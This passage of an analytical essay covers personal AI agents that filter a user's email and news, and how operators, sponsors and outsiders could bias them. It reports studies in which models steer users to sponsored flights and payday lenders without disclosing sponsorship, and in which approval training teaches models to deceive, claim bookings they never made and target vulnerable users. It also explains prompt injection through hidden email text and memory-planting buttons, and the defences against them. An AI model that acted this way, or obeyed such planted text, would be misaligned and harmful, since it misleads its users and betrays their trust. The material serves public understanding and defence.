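The first requirement is public access to capable models and computing power. A small company can build an agent on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a change in the supplier's strategy could put it out of business. Open-weight models are less risky to build on, but the largest suppliers in 2025 included Meta, Google and Chinese companies. Kapoor and colleagues expected Meta and Google to use licence terms to prohibit agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, and noted that Chinese models must follow the Chinese government's rules on content. They therefore want democracies to pay for public models and for affordable computing for people whose own machines are too weak to run them.

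They also ask competition regulators to stop platforms from shutting agents out. A regulator could forbid a platform from blocking agents that use its ordinary web pages, or require it to provide a direct connection for authorised agents. Rules on data portability could let users take their data to another provider.

Kapoor and colleagues' remaining proposal is shared infrastructure. Credentials would show what an agent can do and who answers for it, and could certify that it owes loyalty to its user. Open protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that process online payments, would check transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation, and give users a way to seek redress. Technical standards would support all of these. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job,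 while platforms combine many. But Google also started with one job, and a clearinghouse that every agent had to use would have considerable power over which agents could operate.

Kapoor and colleagues then answer three groups of objections. Some critics doubt that platform agents will be a problem, since agents may remain unreliable and expensive, websites may block them, or people may prefer a convenient agent from a company they know. They reply that even part of the danger would justify moving toward agent advocates. Since 2025, several companies have begun selling always-on agents to the public, which answers much of the doubt about reliability and cost. Convenience is still a serious objection, because people who already have a Google account can turn on Google's agent for free, and an independent agent would need to be noticeably better to win them over.

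Other critics argue that agent advocates aren't feasible. They say that nobody has solved the problem of making an AI reliably loyal to its user, that the companies that build advocates will face the same temptation to profit from them, and that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these obstacles are serious, but answer that an agent, unlike an alternative social network, can be useful to its first user. Someone who joins a new network finds few friends there, but an agent can fetch posts from the network those friends already use. This advantage depends on access that platforms have reason to deny.

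The last group of objections concerns problems that agent advocates would leave unsolved, such as criminal use, harmful interactions among many agents, and lost jobs. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agent advocates address only the harms of platform agents and, with suitable safeguards, would be a Pareto improvement, making some people better off and nobody worse off. That claims too much, because they concede elsewhere that a decentralized agent economy would be riskier than one run by platforms, and a fraud victim whose attacker used an unsupervised agent would be worse off. They could more plausibly claim that the benefits outweigh such harms.

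### LeCun's argument for many assistants

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who left Meta to found AMI Labs, cares less about the loyalty of any one assistant than about how many different ones exist. He expects everyone to get their information through assistants. Every model has some bias, as every newspaper does, and societies cope with biased newspapers by having many of them. If a few companies supply all the assistants, their biases will reach nearly everyone. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun said culture and democracy would both be "in big trouble" without diverse assistants built on an open foundation model, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

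Training a leading model costs more than most countries, universities or newspapers can afford. LeCun proposes a shared open model that each could adapt to its own language and values. He is promoting Project Tapestry, which would train such a model by federated learning, where each partner trains a copy on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The project combines these changes into a common model and sends it back for another round. A national archive could thus help train the model on its collections without handing them over.

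At VivaTech, LeCun said Tapestry was already happening and pointed to national models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. Those models show that institutions outside the biggest companies can build and release AI, but Tapestry aims to have many partners jointly train a model good enough to compete with the leading ones, and the national models don't show that this is possible. LeCun has said he hopes to have Tapestry in production by early 2027.

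Critics reply that criminals can use open models too. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw a copy that turns out to be dangerous. LeCun compares restricting open models to the resistance that printing met in the fifteenth century, and says people will deal with AI's abuses as they dealt with spam and email scams. The comparison with printing works well for a model that summarises the news but less well for one that can carry out a cyberattack, because a book can't act on the instructions it contains. But closed models offer only partial protection since, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, users regularly get around their safeguards.

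The more important weakness for a filter is that the operator of an open model can still put other interests ahead of the user's. A company could download Tapestry's model, instruct it to favour advertisers and offer it as a free assistant. Its users could no more see those instructions than a dot's users can see OpenAI's. Because the model is open, a rival could build a better assistant on it, but users who don't know that the first one favours advertisers would have little reason to switch.

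LeCun's comparison with newspapers also depends on people encountering more than one source. Even in a country with 50 assistants, someone who relies on one still gets all their news through a single set of biases. If all 50 start from the same global model, they may share many of those biases. A diverse market is valuable because it makes it harder for one company to influence a whole country, but Ruth also needs a loyal agent or a second source.

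### How each way of paying affects the filter

The operator's income is a better guide to its incentives than its choice of model.

| Who pays | What brings the operator more money | How this could distort Ruth's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, through a subscription | Subscribers who stay and cost little to serve | The agent favours items that make it look useful, or a cheaper model reads her mail |
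| Advertisers | Attention and purchases | Offers get through more easily than reasons not to buy |
| Her employer | Employers who renew because staff get more done | Work comes before family, and criticism of the employer may not appear |
| The public, through taxes | Continued support from the government that provides the money | Official announcements get prominence, and reports that embarrass ministers do not |

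Subscription comes closest to aligning the operator's interests with the user's, since Ruth can cancel. But she notices clutter more readily than missing items, so the operator gains by reducing complaints even if the agent gets no better at finding what matters. The operator also saves money when the agent reads less or uses a weaker model. Users pay for dots through ChatGPT plans that cost from $20 to $500 a month, and the larger jobs a dot starts count toward each plan's usage limits. One of the tasks OpenAI advertises is watching for rises in subscription prices, and it has a conflict of interest when the subscription is its own.

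An operator funded by advertising sells Ruth's attention. An advertiser gains nothing when an agent tells her that her old washing machine needs only a new hose. The operator can limit this conflict by labelling advertisements and keeping them out of the ranking, but the better its user model, the more an advertiser will pay to use it. Many operators have several kinds of income. ChatGPT has paying subscribers and personalised advertisements, and the controls for those advertisements sit beside the controls for memory in its new privacy menu, according to India TV News' *ChatGPT Privacy Center rolling out soon*. This doesn't show that a dot's memories influence the advertisements, but an operator may have advertisers to please even when users pay for its agent.

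An employer has good reasons to pay for a filter, and Ruth's school will usually want the same things from her work email as she does. Their interests differ when the school plans to cut staff. A message from her union may then be the most important one she gets that week, but the school, which controls the account, may consider it a distraction. She would be better off getting news about her job through an agent the school doesn't administer.

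Public funding removes the need to sell anything and can support languages and groups of users too small to interest a company. Kapoor and colleagues see public AI as protection against both corporate and political control, but funding alone doesn't prevent political control. They give the example of Chinese models, which must follow the government's rules on content, and this shows how a state can use its authority over developers. A public body could reduce this risk by paying for an open model and leaving other organisations to run the agents, so that the government that provides the money doesn't write the standing instructions.

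### Running an agent at home

Ruth could avoid these conflicts by becoming her own operator. She would download an open-weight model, connect it to her accounts and write its instructions. Her agent's memory could be a text file, so she could remove the note about her heart by deleting a line. She could also give the agent ten reports split five to five and see which ones it passed on. Nobody could replace the model without her knowledge, so the results of a test she ran in March would still apply in June.

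In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues thought running capable agents on personal devices would probably remain infeasible for some time. But filtering is easier than most of what agents do. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months, and even the much weaker GPT-4o-mini rated posts about as well as a single person in the Alexandria study.

The main hardware requirement is memory. A rough estimate is

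memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space, and fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, so it has to run on a server with several specialised chips. Ruth can therefore run a small model at home, but she would generally have to rent a machine to run the largest open-weight models.

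Speed matters less, since the agent can work overnight. Suppose 200 items arrive in a day and average 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), for a total of 100,000 tokens. The agent also needs to read Ruth's profile, which might be 3,000 tokens long. Reading it once for every batch of 20 items adds 30,000 tokens. A laptop that reads 500 tokens a second would get through all 130,000 in a little over four minutes. Rereading the profile for every item would raise the total to 700,000 tokens and the time to about 23 minutes, which still fits easily into a night.

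The work around the model is harder. Ruth would have to connect each account, repair the connections when a website changed, and protect a computer that holds the passwords to her mail and her bank. She would have to deal with prompt injection without a company's security team to notice an attack. Some platforms would refuse her agent access. If the agent stopped reading the school's messages, she might not find out until she was late to collect her son.

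Ruth would also depend on the model's developer. Being her own operator removes hidden instructions but not what the model learned in training. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, so a filter built on one could treat some political subjects differently from others. Kapoor and colleagues note that users could get around this kind of censorship in 2025 but warn that this may not always be possible. Ruth could compare how two models from different countries handle the same articles, which would reveal some of their differences but none of their shared biases.

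In late 2026, running your own filter for email and public news is practical for a programmer who enjoys maintaining one, but probably not for Ruth, a teacher with a son and a lease to negotiate. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents, and expect open models to matter mainly because small companies can build user-centred agents with them. Ruth would then choose a company that runs an open model for her, charges her directly and lets her read the model's instructions and her memory file. She would have to trust that the company uses the instructions it shows her, but if it didn't, she could take her memory file to a competitor that runs the same model.

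## How operators and outsiders can manipulate the user

Suppose a letting company pays the operator of Ruth's agent to send it tenants, and the agent doesn't tell her about her landlord's offer of a two-year lease at the old rent. She signs with the letting company. To Ruth, this looks the same as if the agent had missed the offer near the end of a long email, because either way she never hears of it.

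### Telling manipulation from persuasion and error

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. This distinction suits a conversation better than a filter, which can mislead through what it selects without stating anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, considers whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm.

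Incentive and covertness are the most useful of these for a filter, because outsiders can look for both without having to settle whether software has intentions. A filtering agent manipulates its user when two things are true:

- It pushes the user's beliefs or actions in a direction that benefits someone else, or that earned the agent a reward in training.
- The push would lose much of its force if the user could see how it worked.

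If the agent shows Ruth both flats and argues for the letting company's, it is persuading her, because she can compare them and disagree. If it overlooks the landlord's offer, that is an error, because nobody gains from it and the next mistake may leave out the company's flat instead. An agent that secretly hides celebrity gossip for Ruth's supposed benefit is paternalistic, but by this definition it isn't manipulating her.

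One omission isn't enough to show which of these happened, but a series might be. If an unbiased agent made 20 mistakes about housing, each equally likely to help or hurt the letting company, the chance that at least 15 would help the company is only about 2%. Ruth can't check this because she doesn't see what the agent withheld, but an auditor might be able to.

### When a sponsor pays the operator

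In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what AI models do when the operator's interests conflict with the user's. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. In the standing instructions, they told the assistant that certain airlines sponsored the company and suggested that it favour them. The assistant then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

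In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The assistant had instructions to promote certain payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit".

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | Over 60%, and 100% without reasoning |
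| GPT-5.1 | 50% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% to 1% |

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The loan results are more troubling because the instructions gave the models a reason to refuse. A loan likely to trap someone in debt doesn't benefit them, yet only one model in this test, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost always left the lenders out.

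The researchers also had users ask to book a flight on a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the settings. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the sponsored one, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, the most protective model in the other tests, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

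### The effect of apparent income

The users' messages included details, such as occupation, that suggested how wealthy they were. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed rich and 49% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models tended to treat the two groups more differently when they reasoned before answering.

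To separate concern for the user's money from concern for the operator's, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the sponsor's commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c − s) ÷ w + γ × r × s

- c is the price of the cheap flight and s is the price of the sponsored one.
- w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate.
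- α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor.
- β is the weight the model puts on the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it puts on the operator's commission.

Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,300. The $700 difference is 35% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a positive β will protect the poorer user more. Most models took the user's cost into account, but they responded less consistently to the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%. Many had a strong baseline tendency to favour the sponsor once the instructions suggested it, rather than favouring it more as the commission rose.

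A rich user who asks for a flight hasn't agreed to pay double, even if protecting poorer users more may sound fair. A filter with access to bank alerts and email would also have much better evidence of its user's wealth than a job title provides.

### How far the sponsor results reach

The experiment measured how models respond to an operator's hint, so it doesn't show that they favour advertisers on their own. Wu and colleagues also treated the cheaper flight as better for the user, although a real traveller might pay more for a convenient departure. The set-up also differs from ChatGPT's advertising. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it won't let advertisements alter the chatbot's replies. The results show how easily an operator could bias its agent, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI does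 so.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the exact percentages are unreliable. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and both OpenAI models recommended a payday lender in every trial. But GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results. Small details of the set-up also changed the results a great deal. At first, the AI judge could read the models' private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared, and it concluded that the models had hidden the sponsorship only 3% of the time, far below the original study's figure.

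Operators can reduce the problem by telling a model to put the customer first, but this isn't reliable. It worked for many of the models Wu tested, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues had the user do this, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Ruth could ask for such a table when she books a flight. It would help less with her morning briefing, where she hasn't asked a question and doesn't know what there is to compare. The table would also omit the landlord's offer if the agent never retrieved it.

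### Whether users notice advertisements

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and recommended a relevant product. For example, it might tell someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan to use a particular calorie-tracking app.

In one experiment, 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots, which included no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones in their answers. The participants didn't know that the experiment was about advertising. Among those whose chatbot labelled its advertisements, 49% didn't notice any. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and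 intrusive.

The second part of the definition predicts this change of opinion, since the advertisements depended on people not recognising them. The 49% is a rough figure because each group had only about 60 people. A newer model might write advertisements that are harder to spot, and people may have become more suspicious since 2024.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, which provide better evidence of influence on purchases than whether people liked an answer. People selected randomly chosen e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they were placed in ordinary search results. Participants could later keep their book or take a dollar instead, and their choices showed no significant drop in how much the chatbot's customers valued their books. An agent can therefore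 steer purchases substantially without causing obvious regret, which makes the steering harder to detect from complaints.

### Steering political views

In *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* (2024), Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and society, warned that personal agents would be sold as a convenience while directing what people buy, where they go and what they read. She argued that agents' power comes more from shaping the surroundings in which people form opinions than from arguing with them. Judith Donath, who studies online social interaction between people and with machines, put more emphasis on people's relationships with bots. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of experts, she predicted that by 2030 people would turn to bot companions for advice on matters from clothes to marriage, and would increasingly seek their approval.

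Laboratory experiments give these warnings some support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The models shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

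The advantage came largely from how much information the models could supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. An agent that sends one-line summaries would lose much of this advantage, unless it could draw the user into a longer conversation.

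In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

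| | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is too small for an experiment of this size to reliably distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they make participants sit through an argument, which a chatbot can't make its ordinary users do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no real-world sign of the persuasive power that AI shows in studies.

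This is good news about chatbots that slip political arguments into other conversations, but it is weaker evidence about filters. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but a filter handles political news every day. The chatbot could add arguments but not remove any, and its users still got their news elsewhere. They also already held a view on the policy, whereas Ruth may have no view on a council budget until she reads about it in her briefing.

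No one has tested the effect of controlling everything a person reads. The calculation that took Ruth from 50% to 77% describes an ideal reader, whereas real people forget what they read, distrust some of it and talk to their neighbours. Crawford's concern about the surroundings in which people form opinions remains unresolved, but it now seems doubtful that an agent can easily persuade its user in passing.

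Teaching people about AI may help when the persuasion happens in conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief intervention offers some protection. It's less clear what a warned user could do about a one-sided selection of information, since every item may be sound.

### Training that rewards the wrong thing

An agent can learn to manipulate without any sponsor or political aim. Developers often train models on approval. Users, or a program that predicts users' ratings, score the model's answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This rewards any answer people approve of, including one they approve of only because they don't know it is wrong.

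Suppose Ruth's agent sometimes can't log in to the school's website. If it says so in her briefing, she finds the message annoying and approves of the briefing 60% of the time. If it instead writes "no school news today", she approves 90% of the time unless she finds out that this was false, in which case she never approves. If she finds out 1 time in 20, she approves of the false briefing 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, so training on her approval would favour it over the honest one. The honest briefing would get more approval only if she discovered the falsehood more than a third of the time.

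The false message meets the definition of manipulation even though nobody in this example wants Ruth to miss school news. It earns a reward by changing what she believes, and it would stop working if she could see what had happened.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams and colleagues, gave an early demonstration that training a model on user approval can teach it to manipulate users. The researchers trained small open-weight models on approval from simulated users, in settings that included emotional support and travel booking. In the booking setting, a model learned to claim it had made reservations when it hadn't. In another experiment, where only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

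Such targeting is hard to catch by testing. An evaluator who tried the agent as 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing the vulnerable 2% entirely. A personal agent's user model may also contain the information needed to identify vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to remove bad answers, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

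That study used simulated users, who may be easier to fool than people or be fooled by different things. But a milder version of the problem soon reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Its tests with users had looked good, possibly because people liked the flattery.

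Rewards other than approval can also cause trouble. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. An operator that trains its agent to keep subscribers or get briefings opened could run into the same problem, especially if alarming or flattering summaries get better results.

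Some agents also skew their recommendations for reasons nobody has identified. *Et Tu, Brute?* tested 13 agents with made-up users and no sponsor, and 8 systematically recommended more expensive options to users who seemed wealthier. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the price gap after the same request was only about $20.

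This looks more like a consistent error than manipulation, because the researchers found no reward or beneficiary behind it, but the user still pays too much. Hiding some personal information didn't reliably help, since the agents could infer wealth from what remained. When the researchers blocked information about employment, GPT-5.5's gap on health insurance grew by 40%. Blocking financial information removed most of the gap. For most of the capable models, a firm price limit did too, so Ruth would do better to ask for a flight under $150 than for a cheap one.

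### Why outsiders write for the agent

A company that wants a user's attention used to need a subject line the user would open, but now it must first get past the user's agent, a bottleneck Lanier predicted. The agent reads every message to the end, including text the user would never see, and a phrase that works on one agent may work on every other agent that runs the same model.

Much of this writing is harmless. A school that puts "pick-up is at 2:15 today" in the first line of its email helps both the agent and Ruth. But a shop that calls every sale urgent is trying to exploit the agent's judgement of urgency, as it once exploited hers. Advertising aimed at agents has become common enough that *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver it through the tools agents use.

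Propagandists can also try to reach people through what their agents read. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and had few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of answers and attributed them more to gaps in reliable coverage than to deliberate seeding. If that explanation is right, filters are most vulnerable on subjects few journalists cover, such as a town council's budget. Research from August 2026 found that agents can pick up bias from the social media posts they read.

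### Planting recommendations in memory

Some companies have tried to change what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

A company puts a button marked "Summarize with AI" on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeys, it stores the instruction alongside the user's real preferences and may favour the company in later conversations, even after the user has forgotten the button. Free software lets any website add such a button.

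A planted memory could do a lot of damage in a filter. Suppose Ruth's agent passes on articles that score at least 1 and adds 0.5 to anything from a source its memory lists as trusted. If a planted memory adds a property company to that list, the company's article that deserves 0.6 would score 1.1, so it would get through and rank above an independent article that scores 1.0. One click would let the company influence every later briefing. Microsoft gives a similar example, in which an assistant told to treat one outlet as the most reliable draws its daily news summary from that outlet alone.

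Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the earlier behaviours in its own Copilot. The report is therefore good evidence that marketers want to influence assistants' memories, but weak evidence that they have influenced many users.

Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead, look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. With one of OpenAI's dots, Ruth couldn't delete a single memory without deleting the whole dot.

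### Prompt injection and its defences

The summary button works only if someone clicks it, but an attacker can deliver an ordinary prompt injection simply by sending an email. A letting company could use white text on a white background to tell AI assistants to mark its message as urgent and leave out other housing offers. Ruth wouldn't see the text even if she opened the email.

Such attacks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has to infer which parts are instructions. An ordinary email program is not vulnerable in this way because it never treats the body of a message as a command.

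One defence is to train the model to rank its instructions by source. The operator's come first, then the user's, and text from emails or web pages should have no authority. This helps against outsiders but strengthens the operator. Maier and colleagues point out that the same ranking makes a sponsor's hint in the standing instructions effective. A model that reliably obeys its operator over everyone else would be better at ignoring the letting company's hidden line, but also at following an operator's instruction to favour that company.

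Developers also use software to detect known attacks, and they train models on examples of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser tests succeeded about 1% of the time, which was a large improvement. But an agent that filters someone's messages reads text from strangers all day. If Ruth's agent received one attack a day and each had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one succeeding within a year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. Newer models may resist better, and most people won't face a skilled attack every day.

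Published results can also overstate how well defences work against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and universities, tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

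A stronger approach limits what an attack can do even when it fools the model. OpenAI's read-only limit on dots without a task is one example. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a more extensive defense called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. Another reads the untrusted emails and pages but can't change the plan or use any tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a bank statement to a stranger. With these security guarantees, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

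These designs protect Ruth's money and private data much better than they protect her beliefs. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the system can't stop an email from making the agent summarise that email falsely, because a false summary sends no data out of the system and misuses no tool. Such an email could make the agent describe a rent increase as a discount in Ruth's 7:00 briefing without breaking any of CaMeL's rules.

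## How dependence grows and what it costs

Ruth could catch a false summary by opening the email behind it. She might well do that in her first week with the agent, but after several hundred accurate summaries she probably wouldn't. By then she might also struggle to manage without the agent or to switch to another.

### Four kinds of dependence

Practical dependence means the user can no longer handle the incoming information alone. Ruth gets 40 emails a day. If she stops sorting them herself, about 3,600 have piled up after three months, and if she then loses the agent for a week, she has to search the pile for anything from her son's school. Senders add to the problem if they write more often because they know software reads their emails.

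Epistemic dependence means that the user has no independent way to check whether the agent is right. Ruth may be perfectly able to read the local paper, but if she hears about the council only from her briefing, nothing will contradict a week of one-sided reports. A colleague who uses the same agent just as much, but also talks politics in the staff room, depends on it less in this sense.

Emotional dependence means the user wants the agent's company or approval, or feels uneasy without it. An agent that texts every morning and asks how the talk with the landlord went can come to feel like a friend, and the user is then probably less likely to replace it, even if it is a mediocre filter.

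Commercial dependence means the user can't take the user model elsewhere. A new agent would have to learn again that Ruth dislikes football but needs to know when a match closes the road. Duet's head start from an existing Claude account is convenient, but it also gives users a reason to stay with Anthropic. This lock-in isn't technically necessary. Short profiles did nearly as well as long ones in Park's study, so a few pages of plain text might carry over most of what a new agent needs. But Ruth's old operator would have to hand those pages over, and it has less reason to fix what she complains about if she can't easily leave.

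### How one user stopped checking

In late November, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) described in *Blame My AI Agent* how his habits had changed. For years he had emptied his inbox every day, mostly by snoozing messages he hadn't answered, and he suspected he spent more time managing email than replying to it. Then he had Muse, a dot and Duet each send him a morning summary of the news and his inbox. At first he didn't trust them and kept reading the inbox as well. A few months later he was comfortable giving up control, largely because the agents were so good at filtering out what didn't matter. He has since had Muse build a running checklist of messages that need a reply, which he calls an inbox for his inbox.

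Siegler still writes every reply himself because he wants to know what goes out in his name. So he supervises what the agents send, but no longer what they withhold. He evidently expects some messages to be missed, since the title of his column is his excuse to people he hasn't answered.

This is one enthusiast's account, and his set-up is safer than most because three agents read the same mailbox. If one leaves out a message, another may include it in its summary. But he is running all three to find out which he likes best, and he will lose that check if he settles on one.

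A trial period like his is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose Ruth reads her whole mailbox alongside the agent for 30 days and finds no important omission. An agent that withheld something important on one day in ten would pass this test only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so she can rule out a filter that bad. But an agent that did so on one day in 30, or about a dozen times a year, would pass 36% of the time. She would also have to repeat the test whenever the operator changed the model.

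### Automation complacency

Psychologists call this decline in checking automation complacency and have studied it since cockpits became automated. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as occurring when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performance suffers. Both experts and beginners are prone to it.

Dependence grows partly because people are bad at watching for rare events. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain this kind of attention efficiently for hours. A reliable system makes this worse, because each check takes effort and nearly always finds nothing, so people check less and come to think the system is more competent than it is.

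Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), using a flight simulation with 24 adults. The participants steered a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and was meant to correct any that went out of range. Each ten-minute block contained 16 of these faults, and the participants had to catch the ones the software missed. For some participants, the software corrected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9.

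After the fourth block, people whose software varied were catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. People whose software was constant kept catching few of them, and it made no difference whether they had the better version or the worse one. When the software failed completely in the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant software improved but still did worse than the others.

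In this experiment, then, people's attention dulled because the software never changed, however often it failed. A separate paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, reports that highly reliable systems make complacency more likely. It describes a study in which people caught more failures when the system failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

In the journal version of the gauge experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) added that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. This is little comfort to Ruth, who has a filter so that she can do other things. Her job is also harder than theirs, because a fault that the software missed still showed on the screen as a gauge out of range, whereas a withheld email doesn't appear in the briefing, however carefully she reads it.

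Current AI agents produce the same overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

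Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

People seemed to become more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest a similar pattern. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another began verifying things again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

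If filters work the same way, an obvious error like Apple's false news alerts would send users back to their sources for a while, but an omission would not.

### The epistemic filtering model

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind use a mathematical model to explore what happens to people's values when an AI shapes what they see and the world keeps changing. The model contains no data from real users, so it can only show what follows from its assumptions.

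The model tracks three positions. Each is a long list of numbers in the paper, but is easier to picture as a point moving along a line.

- V is the user's current values.
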